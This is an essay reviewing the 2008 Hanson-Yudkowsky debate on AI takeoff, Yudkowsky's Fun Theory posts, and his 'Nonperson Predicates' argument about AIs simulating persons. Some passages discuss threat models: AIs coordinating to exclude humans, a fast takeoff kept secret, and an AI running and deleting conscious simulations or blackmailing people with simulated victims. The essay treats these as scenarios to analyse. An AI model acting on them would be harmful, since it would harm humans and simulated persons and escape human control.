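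In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December), Yudkowsky attacked the hope of building an AI without knowing how intelligence works. His examples included running neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as the brain, waiting for the internet to become intelligent, and entering huge numbers of common-sense facts. He compared such plans to hitting the problem "with a really big rock". He granted that copying a brain or rerunning evolution would work eventually, but he expected real progress to come from insight, as it had when chemistry replaced alchemy. Hanson answered that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging.

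Brute computing power has worked far better than Yudkowsky expected. In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously". In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet started the modern boom in deep learning. It ran on graphics chips, which allowed it to be much larger. Insight mattered too. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way with the paper that introduced the transformer, even on the hardware of the time.

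Yudkowsky's second objection has held up better. He wrote that even if people could build an AI they did not understand, they would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good. This objection still applies to today's more capable AI, because developers still cannot read a model's goals from its weights.

### Would people be safer among many AIs?

Yudkowsky did not think a shared takeoff would save anyone. He argued that biological brains could not install the improvements that AIs traded with each other, so humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and cannot adopt new technology. In the comments on *Wrapping Up* he added that the AIs would all gain by excluding such slow and useless partners from the system.

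Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, on 9 December, he accepted that unproductive people might receive only a tiny fraction of future income, but thought this would be plenty in such a rich world. Yudkowsky answered that AIs able to inspect each other's source code could easily agree to exclude humans. There is some historical support for his view, since many legal systems have protected property for some groups while denying it to others.

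Hanson was still not alarmed in September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people will know more later and that money spent now cannot be spent then. Readers disagree about how dangerous he thinks AI is. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put his chance of "doom" below 1 per cent, while a commenter remembered him giving about a 30 per cent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Both could be right if he does not regard every future without humans as a disaster.

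### The reasons people give

By 6 December Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for weeks, and Yudkowsky began to ask why. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* he wrote that people often dismissed his ideas about AI because he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason, since they didn't object to his writing on rationality on the same grounds. He suspected that the ideas had immediately reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and that they had then looked for a more respectable objection. He expected that if he got a PhD, they would ask for tenure at a major university. Eric Drexler's critics had told him to supply technical details for his vision of nanotechnology, or to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years on the details and earned the degree, but Yudkowsky had never heard that those critics changed their minds.

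He then applied the idea to his dispute with Hanson. Both believed that two rationalists should not agree to disagree. If their real reasons had been easy to state, he argued, they would have settled the matter at their first meeting. The reasons that remain are usually hard to put into words, such as an intuition or the habits of a profession, or hard to admit, such as pride. He thought people could fairly ask each other about the reasons that are hard to put into words, but should leave each other to examine the embarrassing ones privately.

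Hanson replied that there need not be one true objection, because many factors can count at once, including a PhD and the opinions of experts. This weakens the Drexler example, because a critic with five doubts may well stay unconvinced after Drexler removes one, even though that doubt was sincere.

On 10 December, in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky used a coin toss to show how trust affects disagreement. Suppose Ann's evidence favours heads by 4 to 1, so she tells Ben the chance of heads is 80 per cent. Ben, who has separate evidence, answers 25 per cent, or 3 to 1 for tails. If he took her evidence at full strength, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and she should adopt his figure. But if he thinks she is overconfident and counts her evidence as only 2 to 1, his favours tails by just 6 to 1. If Ann still trusts her own 4 to 1, she will then settle on 40 per cent. (The ebook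 prints 57 per cent, which does not follow from these odds.) Ben stays at 25 per cent, and they can now only argue about how far to trust Ann. Yudkowsky thought that real arguments which got this far usually ended in "psychoanalysis and noise".

### The last statements

Hanson had begun to withdraw from the debate on 7 December with *Wrapping Up*, because it had taken more time than he had. He thought the disagreement depended on how powerful architecture is and how quickly people, or an AI, can find new architectural insights. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

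Yudkowsky gave a different diagnosis the next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He thought Hanson treated minds as black boxes, much like cheap humans, and never asked what would happen if someone made the brain bigger or better designed. Yudkowsky could not believe that the world would change so completely with the first living things and again with human intelligence, but not a third time. Hanson answered that any useful forecasting model must leave out detail, and that specialists in economic growth were the best judges of which model to trust. Yudkowsky doubted that experience with humans qualified them. They discussed asking one of Hanson's colleagues, the economist Garrett Jones, but Jones already knew and liked Hanson's paper.

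In *What Core Argument?*, on the 10th, Hanson complained that he could find little argument to answer. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI's power would grow by over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which means doubling every two and a half hours. He reasoned that humanity is about ten orders of magnitude larger than one human, and that the AI would start out much weaker than one human. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, and that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson's twenty insights would give six orders of magnitude, so on Yudkowsky's figures they might be enough. But Hanson was measuring something like economic output and Yudkowsky never said what he was measuring, so comparing their figures did not resolve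 the disagreement.

On 11 December, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn things rather than knowing them, and that it depends mostly on architecture, which comes from deep insights. He also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

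They also disagreed about what a Friendly AI would mean for everyone else. Hanson had called it "a God to rule us all" and warned that many people would treat an attempt to build one as an act of war. Yudkowsky protested that its makers would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than give it their own opinions. Hanson replied that this was still a choice its makers had made for everyone, and Yudkowsky addressed that objection four days later in *Not Taking Over the World*.

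## The first Fun Theory posts and "Nonperson Predicates"

Hanson's complaint about a God to rule us all moved the argument from what an AI could do to what its makers should want from it. In *Not Taking Over the World*, on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how he would use unlimited power without taking over the world. Doing nothing would still be a choice, he argued, because a person who could cure every disease and declines to has decided that the sick will stay sick. He allowed that someone who feared destroying the world would be right to leave the power alone. But anyone who used it would have no enemies to crush or rebels to watch, and so could not claim that treating people badly was necessary.

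The thought experiment had changed his views. He had once assumed that the best plan was to become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. But a mind with infinite computing power can always make itself larger, so there is no maximum to aim for, and he had to ask what rate of growth would be good for it. Population raised the same problem. Someone who can create a quadrillion people can as easily create a quintillion, and still has to say what makes one of those lives worth living.

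Hanson replied that he would make no sudden moves, think very carefully and take advice. He did not see why anyone should put so much thought now into an unlikely situation. The commenter James Miller pointed out that about 100 people die every minute. Another, PK, suggested a market of states, each with its own constitution and resources proportional to the number of people who chose to live there. A third objected that a state able only to expel its members cannot deter someone who breaks the rules and moves on. Billy Brown doubted that any plan could satisfy everyone, since giving individuals whatever they want would destroy the traditional and collective ways of life that some of them value most.

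Yudkowsky had sketched his own preference four days earlier in *What I Think, If Not Why*. Because people are happier when they steer their own lives, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and disappears when nobody needs it. He called this a merely human guess and would not have programmed it into an AI. On 16 December, in *Visualizing Eutopia*, he argued that imagining a good future is difficult but worth trying.

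### What people would do all day

Opponents of much longer lives often ask what anyone would do with the time, without trying to answer. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, posted on 17 December, Yudkowsky proposed to answer the question. He wanted to know how much fun there is in the universe, whether people will ever run out of it, and whether they could be having more. *Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had already listed such questions, including whether a steady increase in fun would take exponentially more intelligence.

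Yudkowsky thought people imagine utopias badly because they picture the moment of hearing good news instead of an ordinary day ten years later. "You never have to work again" sounds wonderful to someone who is tired of work, but it doesn't describe what that person would do for the next decade. People also list pleasures they think they ought to enjoy, which he considered unnecessary because, in the words of a summary reposted in *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, there is "no external authority" telling us that the future should not be fun.

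He had practical reasons to care about the answer. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* quotes his January 2009 overview, in which he worried that people will not work towards a future that nobody can imagine wanting to live in. He also complained that critics use the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against life extension and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. An appealing picture of the future may be enough to motivate people, but answering the critics requires an argument that a good life could stay good for thousands of years.

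### Real effort

*High Challenge*, posted on 19 December, begins with the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games contain difficult tasks, so someone will write software to help with them, and then the designers might as well make the games easy. This process ends with a person staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concluded that people should want to replace low-quality work with better work rather than get rid of work altogether.

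Some goals matter only for their result. A researcher who has spent twenty happy years looking for a cure for cancer should still buy one from an alien for thirty dollars, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of the search. But a civilisation that has cured cancer can no longer live for the cure, so over the long run it needs activities that are worth doing in themselves. Yudkowsky thought these require real effort, a real chance of winning or losing, and somebody who experiences them. He considered a life of passive bliss but rejected it, mainly because he did not want to become "a happy blob".

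One commenter objected that a runner's memory of a race is part of the runner's present state, so judging only the end state leaves nothing out. That would be right if a false memory of the race were as good as a true one. Yudkowsky denied that it was, because he thought people could reasonably care whether someone they love is a real person or a convincing chatbot, even if they could never find out. The post relies on that view without arguing for it at length, so a reader who thinks only experiences matter has little reason to accept the conclusion.

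A commenter also disputed Yudkowsky's remark that a race between robot cars is a "purer contest" than a footrace because nobody designs their own leg muscles. The commenter answered that nobody designs their own brain either. Yudkowsky replied that he had written "purer", not "pure", and that people who had rewritten their own minds would be competing with more of what was truly theirs.

One player of the online game World of Warcraft had spent just over 1,000 hours on it in three years, and liked having clear goals and a character that only ever gets stronger. Another player had enjoyed a game of this kind for about a year, while there was a world to explore and rules to learn, and then found it tedious. Invented challenges can evidently hold people's attention for a long time, but the second player's experience suggests that people also need to keep learning something from them.

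### Whether the fun would run out

The next post, *Complex Novelty*, discusses that problem using a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a person living as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and finds nothing more satisfying. He has already written operas, proved new mathematical results and studied the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying and asked whether a long-lived mind would really have so little left to do.

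He used the Rubik's Cube to show how learning uses up fun. A beginner who solves one discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube offers less, and even a larger one does not bring back the first surprise. Cleverer people learn faster and so should run out of fun sooner. But a chimpanzee cannot enjoy the cube at all. Greater intelligence makes some problems too easy to be fun, but it also makes others possible to solve. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, later took up this idea of a "fun space" of non-boring activities and asked which parts of it different kinds of minds could reach.

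Yudkowsky expected the space to grow faster than anyone could use it up. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size, and he thought there would be enough fun even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only with the square of its size. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly larger minds learn. If doubling a mind's size quadruples the fun available, a larger mind that learns twice as fast takes twice as long to use it up, but one that learns eight times as fast takes half as long.

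Yudkowsky used the Busy Beaver problem as evidence that deep insights might never run out. The problem asks how long a simple idealised computer with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No single program can answer this for every number of states, so larger machines keep behaving in ways that earlier methods do not cover. In 2008 mathematicians had proved the answers only up to four states, for which the limit is 107 steps, and they suspected that the limit for five was 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved that figure in 2024, but its general methods failed on about a dozen machines, which needed their own proofs. This fits what Yudkowsky expected, though he did not call his argument conclusive and admitted that few people would want to study slightly larger machines for ever.

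A commenter turned *High Challenge* against this post. If people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, then learning something the slow way would be a pretence, with no true victory in it. Only discoveries new to everyone would count as fun, and there might not be enough of those to go round. This is a serious problem for a theory that insists on real effort. Yudkowsky's own childhood offers a partial answer. He worked on a Rubik's Cube for months and learned a good deal from it, although the solution was in a library book. (When he finally borrowed the book, he found that somebody had reassembled his cube in an impossible position.)

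Another reader thought Yudkowsky had misread Egan. In this reading, Peer makes table legs because a program he calls his exoself gives him new passions at random, not because he has run out of better things to do. The passage supports this, so Peer is a better warning about minds that can make themselves content with anything than about a universe short of interesting things to do.

### Living beside greater minds

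People might have plenty to do and still find that none of it mattered much. In *Amputation of Destiny*, on 29 December, Yudkowsky discussed Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich civilisation whose humans live long, healthy and pleasant lives. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and they are people too. Yudkowsky complained that this reduces the humans to minor characters in their own civilisation. He made the same complaint about Narnia, where Aslan does the important work and the children tag along. He suggested keeping superintelligences out of the areas where humans compete, or else giving the smaller minds emotions that would let them live happily while overshadowed.

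One reader later protested that he was lazy, feared making mistakes and would gladly play games while others decided the important things. Someone replied that choosing this was itself a decision. That is true but does not answer him, since he wanted to make fewer decisions, and a good future presumably has room for people who want that.

The other Fun Theory posts from December were *Sensual Experience*, on work that engages the senses; *Living By Your Own Strength*, on depending on tools people could not make themselves; *Harmful Options* and *Devil's Offers*, on choices that leave people worse off; *Dunbar's Function*, on the size of communities; and *A New Day*, a short piece for New Year's Eve.

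In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky agreed that utopias put readers off partly because they sound dull, but he gave two other reasons. They sound homogeneous because an author has to describe particular ways of living, and they sound alien because anything very different makes people uncomfortable. Yudkowsky's December posts are most useful on dullness, while PK's market of states was a better attempt to address homogeneity.

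The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagined a "solved" world in which technology can do almost anything. Machines would take people's jobs and also remove the practical point of much leisure. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a machine might be better than parents at bringing up children. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom saw value in activities pursued for their own sake and in challenges people set themselves, but he gave more weight to pleasure. He also separated feeling bored, which technology could switch off, from leading a life that really is boring. He pointed to purposes that depend on who does the work, such as keeping up a tradition or doing something for a friend who wants it from you in particular. This answers the worry about copied insights better than anything in *Complex Novelty*, because a machine cannot make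 such tasks pointless by doing them well.

### Models that might be persons

The Fun Theory posts assume that an AI helps people to live well. In *Nonperson Predicates*, posted on 27 December, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI might create and kill enormous numbers of people merely by trying to understand humans.

Yudkowsky began with early astronomers, who predicted the motions of the planets with cycles and epicycles. Later astronomers did much better with models in which simplified planets pulled on one another and moved step by step. These models were so accurate that astronomers found Neptune from its effect on Uranus. An AI that lives among humans will also look for accurate models, including models of why people say they are conscious. The most accurate one may be a simulation so detailed that it says it is conscious for much the same reason a human does. Yudkowsky thought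 that such a model could be a person, though not necessarily the same person it modeled. An AI tries out many hypotheses and discards those that fail, so if each one is a person, the AI might kill trillions of people in the course of ordinary thinking.

His remedy was a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test returns 0 only if the computation is certainly not a person. In *Nonperson predicate* (2015), Yudkowsky restated the two answers as "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know".

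| | Test returns 0: "Definitely not a person" | Test returns 1: "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is not a person | Correct. The AI may run it. | Allowed error. The AI loses a harmless and perhaps useful model. |
| The computation is a person | Forbidden error. The AI may create a person and then delete it. | Safe. The AI does not run it. |

A nonperson predicate requires less than a full theory of consciousness. Anyone can tell that an even number greater than 2 is not prime without knowing which odd numbers are. Similarly, a programmer might be able to certify that a model of planetary orbits is not a person without knowing exactly what makes a brain conscious. Some commenters objected that personhood comes in degrees and has no sharp boundary. The predicate can allow for this if it never certifies borderline cases. Another commenter's suggestion, that the capacity for pleasure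 may matter instead of personhood, is harder to accommodate, because the predicate could then approve a model that suffers as an animal does.

A test that always returns 1 never makes the forbidden error, but it also never lets the AI run anything. It is harder to clear useful models of people, because those are the most likely to resemble people. Yudkowsky hoped for a toolbox of several tests, so that a computation could go ahead if any one of them cleared it. This lets more models through, but a single faulty test can then let a person through too. The error rate must also be very low. If an AI considers a trillion models that are persons and its tests wrongly clear one in a million, it still runs a million of them. A test also cannot run the model to find out, because that may already create the person. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test, or at least "no nontrivial ones".

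One commenter, apparently Hanson, asked why the programmers had to solve this problem instead of leaving it to the AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. His answer is good but incomplete, since the programmers could restrict the AI to crude models of people while it worked on the question. They would still need some assurance that the crude models were not themselves people, which amounts to a simple nonperson predicate.

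Tim Tyler suggested that the AI could save its models instead of deleting them, so that nobody was lost. Another commenter noted that the AI would still have to know which models deserved the storage space. Saving a model also wouldn't prevent it from suffering while it ran, for example if the AI simulated someone on fire to learn how people react to burns.

### Making the AI itself a nonperson

In *Nonsentient Optimizers*, which followed within a day, Yudkowsky proposed using the same knowledge to build a powerful AI that was definitely not a person. He answered the objection that any such AI would need a model of itself by arguing that a mathematical sentence can contain a complete description of itself, yet nobody thinks it conscious. This example shows that self-description alone is not enough for consciousness, but it leaves open whether the other things a powerful AI needs would make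 it conscious. His simplest reason for wanting a nonperson was that he was not ready to be a father, since he thought anyone who creates a new kind of person takes on the duty of giving it a good life.

*Can't Unbirth a Child*, on 28 December, gave a stronger reason. Yudkowsky recalled Hanson's advice to think carefully before using unlimited power and added two rules: do only what you must, and avoid what you cannot undo. He then imagined a lonely, sentient AI that creates trillions of others. They are friendly, pay their own way, and care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. When they ask for the vote, humans must either let them decide the future or deny rights to trillions of people. If programmers find they have made a mistake, they can rewrite or switch off an AI that is not a person, but neither act is innocent if the AI is a person.

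### From "mind crime" to research on AI consciousness

Bostrom gave the danger its usual name, "mind crime", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an AI that runs trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned what it wanted. He also considered an AI that blackmails someone by threatening to mistreat simulated people they care about. A test applied only to an AI's hypotheses would not prevent this, because the AI would create victims on purpose.

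Readers of Yudkowsky's post proposed tests. One suggested clearing only computations that do not apply the same kind of step over and over, which would permit "one or two matrix multiplications" and little else. Another thought that anything unable to learn could be cleared, but a detailed simulation of a person with amnesia might pass that test. A third suspected that no program could decide the matter in general, just as none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Even if that is right, it does not rule out a nonperson predicate, which can answer "don't know". Programming tools already work this way when they reject some harmless programs so that they never accept certain kinds of faulty ones.

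Nobody appears to have built or formalised a test that is both safe and useful. Research on the moral status of AI has mostly addressed a different question, whether an AI system is itself conscious, and has answered it with degrees of evidence. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) derives features to look for from scientific theories of consciousness. Finding more of them makes consciousness more likely, but their absence safely rules it out only if the theories are right. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines several competing theories and finds that the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and that the evidence against it in much simpler programs is far stronger. A nonperson predicate would have to return "don't know" for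 those language models, which developers already run.
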